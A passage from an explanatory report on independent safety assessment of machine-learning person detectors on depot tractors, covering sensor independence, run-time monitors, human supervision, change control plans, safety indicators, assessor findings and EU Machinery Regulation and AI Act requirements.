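Mileage alone also does little to show whether the comparison is fair. A fleet that works in sunny cities at moderate speeds should be compared with people driving on the same roads. The human figures are uncertain because drivers do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that raises the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles, and using the higher figure makes any fleet look better. If a company updates its software every few weeks, its record strictly speaking covers many different systems, and it needs to justify combining their results.

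The tractors' manufacturer might offer a record of this kind, say 40 million encounters at other depots without a strike, well over the 15 million needed to support the target of one strike in ten years. But the record covers the detector and scanner together, so it cannot show that the detector is within its own budget, and minor strikes may have gone unreported. The assessor would also ask how many of those encounters involved version 4 of the detector, in depots with similar loads and lighting. If the answer is 3 million, the rule of three allows up to one strike in a million encounters. At this depot that would be one every two years, five times the rate the accountable person has agreed to accept.

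## Checking run-time safeguards, updates and monitoring in service

The depot cannot spend 30 years testing its detector, so the safety case depends heavily on what happens when the detector is wrong. In their report for the UK's nuclear regulator, Adelard expect developers to justify the system as a whole, not just its AI component, using one or more of these claims:

- The system can tolerate the AI component's failures.
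- The failures could cause harm, but other components or people prevent it.
- Some risk remains, but the AI removes larger risks.

The manufacturer can make the first claim for the tractors' false alarms, as long as the detector can apply the brakes but never release them or overrule the scanner. A miss can kill somebody, so the manufacturer needs the second claim for misses. Adelard add that harmless failures are not a sufficient reason to use AI, because a random number generator with safe limits on its output would be equally harmless. The depot still has to show that the detector makes the tractors safer than a scanner alone would.

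### Separate protection channels

The scanner is a separate protection channel, with its own path from sensor to brakes. The detector is allowed 2 misses in 10,000 encounters on the assumption that the scanner fails in only 1 of every 1,000 encounters in which the detector misses somebody.

An assessor asks for proof that the channels are separate. Wiring diagrams help, as do tests in which engineers cut the power to the detector's computer or freeze the camera image during a run and check that the scanner still stops the tractor. These tests can reveal a shared fuse or processor, but not a blind spot that both sensors have.

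Suppose the scanner sweeps a horizontal plane 30 centimetres above the floor. It will not detect somebody lying down to free a jammed cart coupling. The detector misses this person too, because nobody in its training images was lying down. If this happens ten times a year, the year's encounters might look like this:

| Person in the path | Encounters | Detector misses | Scanner misses | Both miss |
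|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the floor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Anyone else | 499,990 | 90 | 500 | 0.09 |
| Total | 500,000 | 100 | 510 | About 10 |

Each sensor looks acceptable on its own. The detector misses 2 people in 10,000, and the scanner misses about 1 in 1,000. But both miss the same person about ten times a year. If their failures were independent, this would happen about once in ten years, which is the rate the accountable person accepted.

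The mistake was to use the scanner's overall failure rate. Of the 100 people the detector misses, the scanner also misses about 10, so the relevant rate is 1 in 10. The detector's budget then becomes

$$P(\text{detector misses})\le\frac{2\times10^{-7}}{10^{-1}}=2\times10^{-6}$$

That is 2 in a million, or one missed person a year instead of 100. To demonstrate that rate, the whole fleet would need about three years of encounters without a miss. Adding a second scanner near the floor would be much easier. If that scanner missed only 1 in 1,000 of the people lying there, the detector's original budget would apply again. The depot would still have to check that the tractors did not keep stopping for ramps and dropped packaging.

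The assessor cannot wait for operating data to reveal such a problem. Supporting the figure of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 detector misses without a scanner failure, or about 30 years at this detector's rate of 100 misses a year. It is better to list the conditions that could make each sensor fail, look for any that appear on both lists, and have the manufacturer stage those cases with dummies. Besides people on the floor, both lists might include thick dust and a knock that bends the panel holding both sensors.

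Adding a second neural network may help less than adding a different kind of sensor. Developers can train two networks on different subsets of the data, or on the same data in a different order, but Adelard warns that the effect is unpredictable and that each version needs its own tests. Neither method helps if none of the data include people lying down. All 50 tractors run the same detector, so they have the same blind spot.

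### Simple monitors and safe states

A monitor watches for signs of trouble and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down. Adelard distinguish monitors by what they check:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example at the depot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions are within the operating domain | A light meter that slows the tractor below 50 lux | The meter is in the light, but the person is in a cart's shadow |
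| Health | Signs of trouble inside the AI component | A program that looks for low confidence scores | The network gives a wrong answer with a high score |
| Behaviour | Whether the system's actions stay within fixed limits | A speed limiter and a boundary around the indoor floor | The tractor hits somebody while obeying both limits |

A light meter is a simple monitor because it measures light directly. Judging from a camera image whether the lighting is suitable is much harder, and Adelard say it may be infeasible with current technology. They suggest narrowing the operating domain to conditions that a monitor can check, or changing the surroundings, for instance by installing more lamps. They also caution against treating a network's confidence score as a probability, because a score of 0.99 does not mean that the network is right 99% of the time.

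For each monitor, the assessor asks where its limit came from, how quickly it reacts, and how often it misses a problem or raises a false alarm. If the manufacturer chose 50 lux because misses become more common below that level, the robustness tests should show that increase. The engineers should also create the conditions each monitor is meant to detect, for example by dimming the lights or disconnecting the camera, and record what the tractor does.

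The fallback has to work in the time available. Braking distance varies with the square of speed, so a tractor that slows from 4 metres a second to a walking pace of 1.4 can stop in roughly one metre instead of six. Slowing down is therefore a good response to many kinds of doubt. But if the monitor takes a quarter of a second to declare the camera signal lost, a tractor at full speed travels another metre, which is half of the two metres in which the detector has to detect a person.

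Even stopping can be dangerous, for instance if the tractor blocks a fire exit or stops just beyond a blind corner with another tractor behind it. The assessor should check where tractors may stop and who can restart them. If the monitors stopped tractors needlessly in only 1 encounter out of 100, the depot would have 20 needless stops every working day, which could tempt staff to disable the monitors.

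### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors compare what the camera sees with the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes SafeML, a method that measures the statistical distance between the two and brings in a person when conditions change. A simple distance of this kind is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

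$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{training}}(x)-F_{\text{recent}}(x)\right|$$

If $x$ is brightness, $F(x)$ is the share of images no brighter than $x$. Suppose 10 percent of the training images were at or below 50 lux, but 35 percent of last week's were. Then $D$ is at least 0.25, and someone should check whether the lamps are failing.

Comparing distributions requires a batch of images, so this method can detect a change at the depot, but too late to protect the first visitor in a dark coat. Other methods judge each image separately. Adelard advise against relying heavily on any of these methods for now. They all assume that the training data match the conditions in service, and some may make the detector itself less accurate.

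To test such a monitor, the manufacturer can leave one kind of person out of the training data, such as people in grey coats, and count how many of them the monitor flags. The assessor also needs the number of ordinary scenes the monitor flags and a description of what the tractor does after a flag, which should be to slow down.

### Human supervision

Adelard describe three degrees of human control. A person "in command" decides whether and when the AI acts, a person "in the loop" takes part in all decisions or only the key ones, and a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. They expect having a person "in the loop" to be the most realistic option for nuclear sites, but note that it may not suit systems that make rapid decisions.

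Human approval of each decision would not suit the tractors, because nobody could approve the detector's decisions in half a second. The depot could instead have a supervisor watch the tractors on a screen with a stop button. At the budgeted miss rate, the supervisor would watch about 5,000 encounters for every one in which the detector missed somebody. By the time the supervisor could tell that the tractor was not braking, it would usually be too close to the person to stop in time. The safety case should therefore give the supervisor no credit for preventing individual collisions.

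People are more useful against problems that develop more slowly. A supervisor may notice that half the lamps are off, or that tractors keep stopping late at one junction, and can park the fleet. Adelard point out that a wrong but plausible output may show no symptoms. If the screen shows only the boxes that the detector draws around people, an aisle looks empty when the detector misses someone in it, so the supervisor also needs the original video.

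Supervisors can trust a system too much because it used to work well, or ignore its warnings because most were false. An assessor therefore wants more than training records. The manufacturer should run a trial in which it plants faults during ordinary shifts, including the last hour of the night shift, and records how many the supervisors notice and how quickly. Supervisors must also be free to stop the tractors without asking a manager who is responsible for deliveries.

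Replacing the supervisor with another AI would raise the same questions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked in a 2026 discussion paper how to evaluate a machine-based supervisor.

### Which changes reopen which claims

Even changing the order of the training data can significantly affect a network, so Adelard expect any change to the data, model or training process to require complete revalidation. They would also repeat the hazard analysis if the new tests revealed new kinds of error.

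That does not reopen the whole safety case:

| Change | What the assessor re-examines | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained network | Misses in every condition, cases that defeat the scanner too, and speed on the tractor's computer | The scanner's certificate and the braking trials |
| New training data | The data requirements and labels, as well as the retrained network | The scanner's certificate and the braking trials |
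| New camera | Whether the old images still resemble what the network receives, then the miss rates and light limits | The scanner's certificate and the braking trials |
| New site | Hazards, floor, lighting, loads, staff rules and how often each condition occurs | Tests of the code, and detector results for conditions that both sites share |
| Heavier carts | Stopping distance, and so the distance at which each sensor must react | Detector results already broken down by distance |

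An update can introduce new mistakes even if it improves average performance. If version 5 misses 60 people a year where version 4 missed 100, it may still miss some people whom version 4 detected. The assessor should ask for a list of these people and check whether they have something in common, such as a new style of vest.

The evidence can also become invalid even if nobody modifies the tractors. This might happen if the depot buys vests in another colour or a camera lens slowly becomes scratched. Adelard want operators to decide in advance how they will notice such changes. They also suggest considering the cost of revalidation while developing the system, since some systems may be practical only if they rarely change.

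### Agreeing on changes in advance

Full reviews can discourage useful updates, because a manufacturer that has to wait months for approval may leave a known weakness in place. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022.

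The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued this non-binding guidance under the same title in August 2025, again recommending three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve.
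- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses pictures of skin lesions. Its plan allows new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs well enough with them. The manufacturer can therefore add two phones without a new application, but would need one to add a thermal camera or a version for patients to use themselves. In another example, the plan covers retraining software that recommends ventilator settings. The retraining still needs a new application because the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

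The FDA wants manufacturers to compare an updated device with both the original and the latest version. This prevents a gradual decline in performance. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be one percentage point worse, ten updates could each pass and together lower performance by ten points.

A version that fails its tests must not go into use. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, for example a broken test computer. An assessor should examine any such explanation closely.

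A plan for the tractors could allow retraining with more images from the same cameras, provided that the new version passes a fresh test, is no worse in any listed condition, and is still backed up by a working scanner in the staged cases. It could also require that the depot can restore the previous version within an hour. Raising the speed limit, removing a scanner or driving into the yard would need a new assessment. The assessor would review the plan once, then sample the records of later updates. If the agreed tests don't include a person lying down, every version can pass them and still be dangerous, so the assessor should review the tests at least as carefully as the list of changes.

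Manufacturers have started to use these plans, though most devices still lack one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent) had a plan, and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the developers had to check that it was no worse than the old version for subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. This shows that a manufacturer can carry out a planned change. To show that the plans make devices safer, researchers would need to compare accident or error rates with and without them.

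### Learning in service

A detector that kept learning in service would soon differ from the version the assessor examined. If each tractor learned separately, the depot could have 50 different detectors within a week. A detector might also learn something unsafe. If staff often overrode the brakes when a tractor stopped for a shadow, it might learn to ignore dark shapes near the floor, some of which could be people.

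Adelard would let a component learn in service only if the system could tolerate any behaviour the component might develop. US aviation policy is less strict. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA separates "learned" AI, which developers train beforehand, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation and needs extra monitoring and evaluation. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit what can change. For the tractors, the sensible course is to collect images in service, retrain away from the depot floor, and test each version before releasing it.

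### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The idea comes from UL 4600. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that crossing the threshold indicates the claim is no longer true. An ordinary performance figure, such as the share of people detected, does not indicate whether a claim still holds. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person detector that misses somebody in more than five successive images. At the tractors' 24 images a second, five misses last about a fifth of a second, during which a tractor travels 0.8 metres.

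For the claim that the detector misses at most 2 people in 10,000 encounters, the depot could count how often the scanner stops a tractor for a person the detector missed. The fleet has 10,000 encounters in a five-day week, so a detector exactly at its limit would produce about two such stops. Suppose the depot sets the threshold at six. If the misses are independent, the indicator would behave like this:

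| True miss rate | Expected misses a week | Chance of six or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 2 | 1.7 percent |
| 4 in 10,000 | 4 | 21 percent |
| 10 in 10,000 | 10 | 93 percent |

A detector at the limit would trigger a false alarm less than once a year on average. One five times as bad would probably cross the threshold in the first week, but one twice as bad could take a month or more, so the depot should also check totals over several months.

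This is a leading indicator, because it can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. It cannot count people whom both sensors miss, so the depot also needs a lagging indicator, the number of times a tractor touches a person, with a threshold of one. A monthly test with a dummy on the floor would check for people both sensors miss without waiting for an accident.

The depot should agree on its response before the tractors start work, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse too many misses. Suppose the detector misses seven people in one week. All the tractors drop to walking pace the same day, and the operations director and the assessor receive the recordings. Investigators find that five of the seven people were temporary staff in grey vests. The depot gives temporary staff orange vests, and the manufacturer adds pictures of grey vests to the training data and retrains the detector under the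 agreed plan. Full speed resumes only when the director accepts evidence that the claim holds again, and the tractors stay at walking pace if the investigators find no cause.

### Continuous assurance in practice

Continuous assurance means keeping the safety case up to date throughout a system's life, using what operators learn in service. Herd and colleagues observe that existing run-time monitors usually report only whether a system has broken a limit, without estimating how likely the system is to fail. Their CUBICS method estimates this likelihood. When a safety argument is made in words, a breach clearly counts against a claim, but *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* points out that a long period without one can increase confidence only indirectly, through periodic expert reviews. A numerical method can include breach-free operation directly,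 though someone still has to justify the numbers.

Evidence from real operations is limited. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, record-keeping and release controls for machine learning in many industries. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic operation or over long periods. The tools often handled one part of the problem, such as detecting a change in the data, without connecting it to the people who had to act or the records an auditor would need. The aviation study mentioned above uses published work and interviews with experts to propose a framework for assurance throughout an aircraft system's life, but it is still conceptual.

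Some of the reviewed systems automatically block a release if a model falls below a safety threshold or its training records are incomplete. The tractors' manufacturer could adopt this fairly cheaply. It would stop an engineer under time pressure from installing an untested version. An assessor would still have to check that the tests behind the threshold include the people the sensors are likely to miss.

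## Reporting findings and meeting legal requirements for third-party approval

The depot's assessor now has a long list of problems, including overloaded carts and people lying on the floor where neither sensor detects them. The operations director needs to know which of them are reasons to keep the tractors parked. Assessors record each problem as a finding that states what is wrong and gives the evidence, and they base their opinion on the findings that are still open.

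### Writing and grading findings

The ISA Working Group want assessors to leave out trivial points, such as spelling mistakes that do not change the meaning, because these distract people from the safety issues. If an assessor sends 200 comments and the one describing a danger is number 143, the project team may not read that far.

A finding should separate facts, calculations and judgements, so that a reader who rejects the assessor's conclusion can still accept the facts. "The dispatch notes list three-tonne loads" is a fact that anyone can check. "The tractor would need 7.7 metres to stop" is a calculation, which assumes the same braking force whatever the load. "The safety case does not support the claim about the scanner" is a judgement. If a finding combines them, a manufacturer who disputes the calculation seems to dispute the dispatch notes as well. The code also warns against subjective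 findings, because an assessor cannot defend them. For example, "the testers ran 12 of the 40 planned trials" is easier to defend than "the testing looked rushed".

ASBO Cooperation, a forum of the bodies that assess changes to Europe's railways, recommends in *Working method of the Assessment Body* that assessors report major concerns at once, by telephone if necessary, and then confirm them in writing. The assessor logs each finding with a priority and tracks it until the client has resolved it, or lists it as open in the final report.

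Neither document prescribes a grading scale, so the depot's assessor has to define one. This is best done in the assessment plan, before anybody knows which grade would delay the project. A simple scale might look like this:

| Grade | Meaning | Example at the depot | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody could be killed or badly hurt, and the safety case has no adequate answer | A loaded tractor cannot stop within the scanner's range | Not acceptable while the finding is open |
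| 2 | The argument has a gap, but a restriction can keep the risk tolerable for now | Nobody has tested braking on a wet floor | Acceptable only if the tractors stay off wet floors |
| 3 | The gap does not affect the present opinion | The training log omits the version of the labelling program | None |

A finding's grade should reflect the danger, whatever the repair costs. The assessor also has to consider the open findings together. A light meter that reacts slowly and a detector that works poorly in dim light might each deserve a grade 2, but together they could mean that a tractor enters a dark aisle at full speed and fails to detect a person there.

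### One finding from start to finish

The overloaded carts make a good example because two organisations share the problem. The assessor's entry might read as follows:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Number, date and grade | Finding 7, 4 March, grade 1 |
| Claim affected | The scanner stops the tractor for anyone the detector misses |
| Facts | In trials with two tonnes of carts, the tractor stopped within 6 metres. The scanner triggers the brakes at 7 metres. February's dispatch notes list 4,000 trips, 600 of them with more than two tonnes. The heaviest load was three tonnes. |
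| Calculation | With three tonnes, the same brakes would need about 7.7 metres |
| Judgement | The safety case does not support the claim for loads above two tonnes, and a tractor could kill somebody whom the scanner had detected |
| Needed for closure | Evidence that a tractor stops in time with the heaviest load it will tow, and that it will never tow more |
| Who must respond | The manufacturer on stopping distance, the depot on loads |

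To avoid giving design advice, the assessor does not name a remedy.

The assessor calls the operations director the same day, and the director limits all 50 tractors to walking pace. At that speed, even a three-tonne load stops in just over a metre.

A week later the depot adds a two-tonne limit to its rules, puts up a notice in the loading bay and asks the assessor to close the finding. The assessor refuses, because a notice does not show that anyone has changed what they load. The next fortnight's dispatch notes show that 30 of 2,000 trips were still over the limit.

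The manufacturer then proposes to cut the top speed from 4 metres a second to 3. The distance covered before the brakes take hold falls in proportion to the speed, and the braking distance falls with its square. With three tonnes, the tractor should therefore stop in

$$1\times\frac{3}{4}+6.7\times\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^2\approx4.5\text{ metres}$$

This is still only a calculation, so the assessor asks for trials. In 30 stops with a three-tonne load, the longest stopping distance is 4.9 metres, about two metres less than the scanner's range. The depot also installs a scale in the loading bay that prevents a tractor from leaving with more than three tonnes behind it.

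Before closing the finding, the assessor watches the scale hold back an overloaded tractor and checks that all 50 tractors have the new speed limit, since the trials used only one. The assessor also reads the revised safety case, which now assumes a maximum load of three tonnes and cites the scale as evidence. The log records the closure on 22 April, who made each check, and the depot's failed first answer. If a new manager wants to raise the speed limit again in two years, the log will show why it was set.

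### The three opinions

An opinion of "acceptable" means that the safety requirements are adequate for this depot and that the tractors meet them.

A verdict of "acceptable with conditions" is useful only if people can check whether the conditions are being met. "No faster than 1.4 metres a second within ten metres of the loading doors, until the manufacturer has tested the detector in low sun" specifies a speed limit, where it applies and when it ends. If the condition were "Take extra care near the loading doors", nobody could tell whether the depot was obeying it. A condition should also reduce the risk straight away. If the only condition is that the manufacturer must finish testing the detector within six months, the tractors can run for up to six months with an untested detector.

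The manufacturer has to make the case for safety, so missing evidence on an important claim is enough for a finding of "not acceptable". The assessor does not have to prove that the tractors are dangerous.

An assessment body's final report on a railway change must include the scope, a summary of the assessment plan, the limitations of the assessment and any conditions for safe use. The depot's report needs the same things, preferably with the conditions on the first page, where a shift manager will find them.

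The client can comment on the draft to correct a wrong version number, supply a document that the assessor missed or dispute the reasoning. The assessor either changes the text or explains in writing why not, but the client cannot lower a grade or delete a finding. If they still disagree, the report should include both positions. For railway assessments, ASBO Cooperation requires the final report to document every issue that the client disputes.

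### When the client overrules the assessor

The operations director decides whether to accept the risk, so the tractors can run even after an opinion of "not acceptable". The assessor then has to make sure the director knows what the risk is. It makes sense to write to the director personally, describe what could happen and ask for a written reply, because a warning may be weakened if it goes through the project manager.

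If that fails, the ISA Working Group expect the assessor to tell the director's employer or the safety authority about the danger and its possible consequences, where the assessor judges this appropriate. If the director accepts the facts about braking on wet floors but considers the risk tolerable because the floor is wet for an hour a year, the assessor may disagree, but recording the disagreement is probably enough. If the director sends out three-tonne loads at full speed while finding 7 is still open, a tractor could kill somebody that afternoon, and the assessor has good reason to contact the regulator. Assessors who are unsure can ask their professional institution for advice.

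### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Even with a favourable opinion from an ISA, the manufacturer needs a CE marking to sell the tractors in the European Union. The marking is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 machinery directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

Manufacturers can check most machinery themselves, under a procedure called module A. Annex I lists the categories that present a more serious risk. Manufacturers can still use module A for the categories in Part B if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but they must always involve a notified body for those in Part A.

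The European Parliament counts six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two, as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, concern safety functions that depend on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. In the second case, the requirement applies only to the built-in system, so the notified body would examine the tractor's detector but not its cart couplings.

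The manufacturer can choose between three routes:

| Route | What the notified body examines | How it would suit the tractors |
|---|---|---|
| Module B, then module C | The design of one type, after which the manufacturer makes sure that every unit matches it | Well, because all 50 are identical, though the body may have to examine a retrained detector again |
| Module H | The manufacturer's quality system, from design to final testing | Well, if the manufacturer expects to release many versions |
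| Module G | Each machine individually | Badly, because it would mean 50 examinations |

A separate department of the manufacturer would be independent enough for IEC 61508, but a notified body and its staff may not design, make, sell, buy, own, use or maintain the machines they assess. They also may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence.

Some of the regulation's technical requirements would help the depot's assessor. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and space, and it must be correctable at all times. Its safety software must record data about its decisions, which the manufacturer must be able to retain for a year, and a log of software versions must go back five years. These records are meant to help manufacturers answer national authorities, so the depot would need a contract that gives its own assessor access to them.

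The depot could also acquire legal duties of its own. Suppose it raised the tractors' top speed without involving the manufacturer, and this made them so much more dangerous that it had to add another scanner and change the safety controls to match. That could count as a "substantial modification", which would legally make the depot the manufacturer.

A notified body's certificate would not have prevented the problem in finding 7, because the body has no particular reason to read the depot's dispatch notes.

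### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The tractors' detector uses machine learning, but the manufacturer froze it before sale. Whether it belongs in Part A depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is not among the 38 terms the regulation defines.

On the narrow reading, "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep changing in service. *Control systems in the new regulation*, a chapter of a French engineering reference work, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If a product needs both to fall under Part A, a frozen network is excluded because it has only the first. The technical requirements give this reading some support, since manufacturers have to assess hazards that could arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and a frozen detector has none.

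Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues for a broader reading. It says the regulation is about what a system can do, so a model trained before sale may count if it adapts its behaviour during operation. Intertek (2025) also acknowledges that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters, so the broader reading would bring in far more products. Intertek sells testing and certification and would gain business from this, though that does not make the reading wrong.

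The regulation itself contains better arguments for the broad reading. It forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. A safety function that kept learning in service would have great difficulty complying, so the two categories would be almost empty on the narrow reading. The European Union also lists grounds for putting a dangerous kind of machine in Part A, including a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, both of which apply to a frozen network.

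The wording seems to favour the narrow reading, but the purpose seems to favour the broad one. Boy, an engineer who wrote a detailed commentary on the regulation, concludes that its treatment of new technology "leaves room for confusion".

An official guide was supposed to settle the matter, though even a finished version would not bind the courts. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) lists Stefano Boy as leader of the subgroup on AI safety functions and mentions a "wide variety of positions" among its experts. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on subjects such as vibration and seat belts on 5 November 2026. The text on AI safety functions was not among them because the drafters had not yet agreed on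 it.

Four industry associations had asked that the two machine-learning categories take effect at least 24 months after the guide settled their meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that assessment by a notified body is crucial to the safe operation of such machines. In March 2026 the associations published a new version of their request that covered only cybersecurity. They gave no reason for dropping the part about AI.

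The cautious course for the tractors' manufacturer is to assume that the detector is in Part A. If that is wrong, the manufacturer will have paid for an unnecessary examination. If it checks the tractors itself and an authority later decides that the detector is in Part A, it may have to take them off the market.

### The AI Act and its amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024, but its provisions take effect in stages. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and those laws require a third party to assess the product. Systems for certain listed uses, such as biometric identification, are also high-risk.

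The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among others. For a product such as a medical device, whoever assesses the device under medical law checks the AI requirements in the same procedure, along with the provider's quality management system. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers can do this only if they also follow harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

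In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the act. They became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates:

| High-risk AI system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
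| Safety components of machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The reasons given for the delay include late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

The last row is the one that matters to the tractors' manufacturer. The amendment moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B, where most of the act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of what the change affects. In principle, the system's manufacturer will need one conformity assessment instead of two. EUROGIP adds that the level of protection will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

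From January 2027 until those requirements take effect, notified bodies will assess machine-learning safety functions against the Machinery Regulation's existing text, which has much less detail about training data than the AI Act.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone. The tractors' detector clearly qualifies. A program that only plans efficient routes probably does not, but one that could send a tractor into the dark yard might. The Machinery Regulation uses "safety component" only for parts sold separately, whereas the AI Act also uses it for built-in ones.

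The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects these rules. An AI system in machinery is high-risk only if the law requires a third party to assess the product. If a frozen detector falls outside Part A, and nothing else about the tractor requires third-party assessment, the detector is not high-risk and the new requirements due by August 2028 would not apply to it. The meaning of "self-evolving", which is undefined, may therefore determine both whether a notified body assesses the detector and whether the manufacturer has to meet the EU's rules on training data.

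### Too few standards, and perhaps too few notified bodies

Harmonised standards matter even when a manufacturer must use a notified body, because both parties can use them to judge what evidence is enough. By April 2026, the standards organisations and the Commission had nearly finished comparing some 670 existing machinery standards with the new regulation, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission plans to carry these standards over, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. In August, EUROGIP reported that there were still no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation.

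In the meantime, machinery manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, which give the same presumption of conformity on AI requirements. But those standards are also late, which is one reason the European Union gave for postponing the act. The amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together.

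Until suitable standards exist, a notified body examining the tractors' detector will have to decide for itself how many test encounters are enough and which kinds of people to include. This is much the same work as an ISA does, and two notified bodies could reasonably ask for different evidence.

It is unclear whether enough notified bodies will have the right staff. The minutes of the April meeting do not state how many can assess machine learning. The Commission's public database shows which bodies each country has designated for each category of machinery, but not how many of their engineers have trained a detector or how long the queue is. The rules on existing certificates should reduce the workload a little, because a manufacturer with a valid type-examination certificate under the old directive can keep it until it expires and ask a notified body to examine only the new aspects, such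 as AI.

For products still in Section A, the amendment uses existing notified bodies to fill the gap. Bodies already designated under a product law, such as the one for medical devices, may also assess AI requirements if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. Their designation will use a new list of codes, one of which covers machine-learning systems that process images and video. Machinery is not on the list because it is no longer in Section A. A notified body for tractors therefore seems not to need the AI code, although the Machinery Regulation does require competence "in the specific field". The manufacturer would do well to ask who in the body would examine the detector and what that person has worked on.

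### Railways, automated cars and the UN

EU railway law has the closest equivalent to an ISA. When a railway company makes a significant change, Regulation 402/2013 requires an independent assessment body to judge whether the company has managed the risks properly and whether the changed system is suitable for meeting its safety requirements. ASBO Cooperation contrasts this judgement with the work of a railway notified body, which checks a product against technical specifications. The assessment body needs expertise in the technology, in risk assessment and in auditing management systems.

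Like the depot's assessor, it concentrates on what it considers the highest risks, even if the company ranks them differently. It may also keep the details of its strategy from the company, because the company might otherwise focus on the parts it expects the assessors to read. The depot's assessor could do the same by not announcing which images the team will inspect.

Some assessment bodies used to check only that the company had gone through each step, and expected a separate ISA to do the technical assessment. But EU railway law does not recognise such a role, with one exception for signalling and control systems. Other authorities could not rely on these bodies' reports without rechecking the work. An official of the EU's railway agency raised the problem in 2018, and the assessment bodies adopted the fuller method the following year.

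Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide that a self-driving car can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it in Great Britain. A named company has to supply the safety evidence and answer for how the car drives. The act also calls for a statement of safety principles, which must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", and the government was consulting on those principles in June 2026. The depot can compare its tractors with an agreed number of strikes, but officials judging a self-driving car will first have to establish how safe a careful and competent driver is.

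The UN regulation on automated driving systems also gives the approval decision to a public authority. The manufacturer writes a safety case, and a national approval authority judges it, usually with help from a technical service it has appointed. The authority also audits how the manufacturer manages safety and has the vehicle tested. Countries that apply the regulation under the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicles recognise one another's approvals. The United States is not party to that agreement, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

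A separate UN group is working on AI in all kinds of vehicle safety systems. It has collected definitions and examples of use. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, its main reference document is unfinished, and the group has asked for until June 2027 to deliver it.

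## How a safety standard is drafted, voted on and revised

Committees are working on standards that would make the tractors' detector easier to judge, but each standard has to get through several rounds of comments and votes, which usually take years.

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), used to add their own supplements to a common set of procedures. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the single rulebook that replaced these. It took effect on 5 October 2026, according to a circular from ISO (2026).

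### From proposal to committee draft

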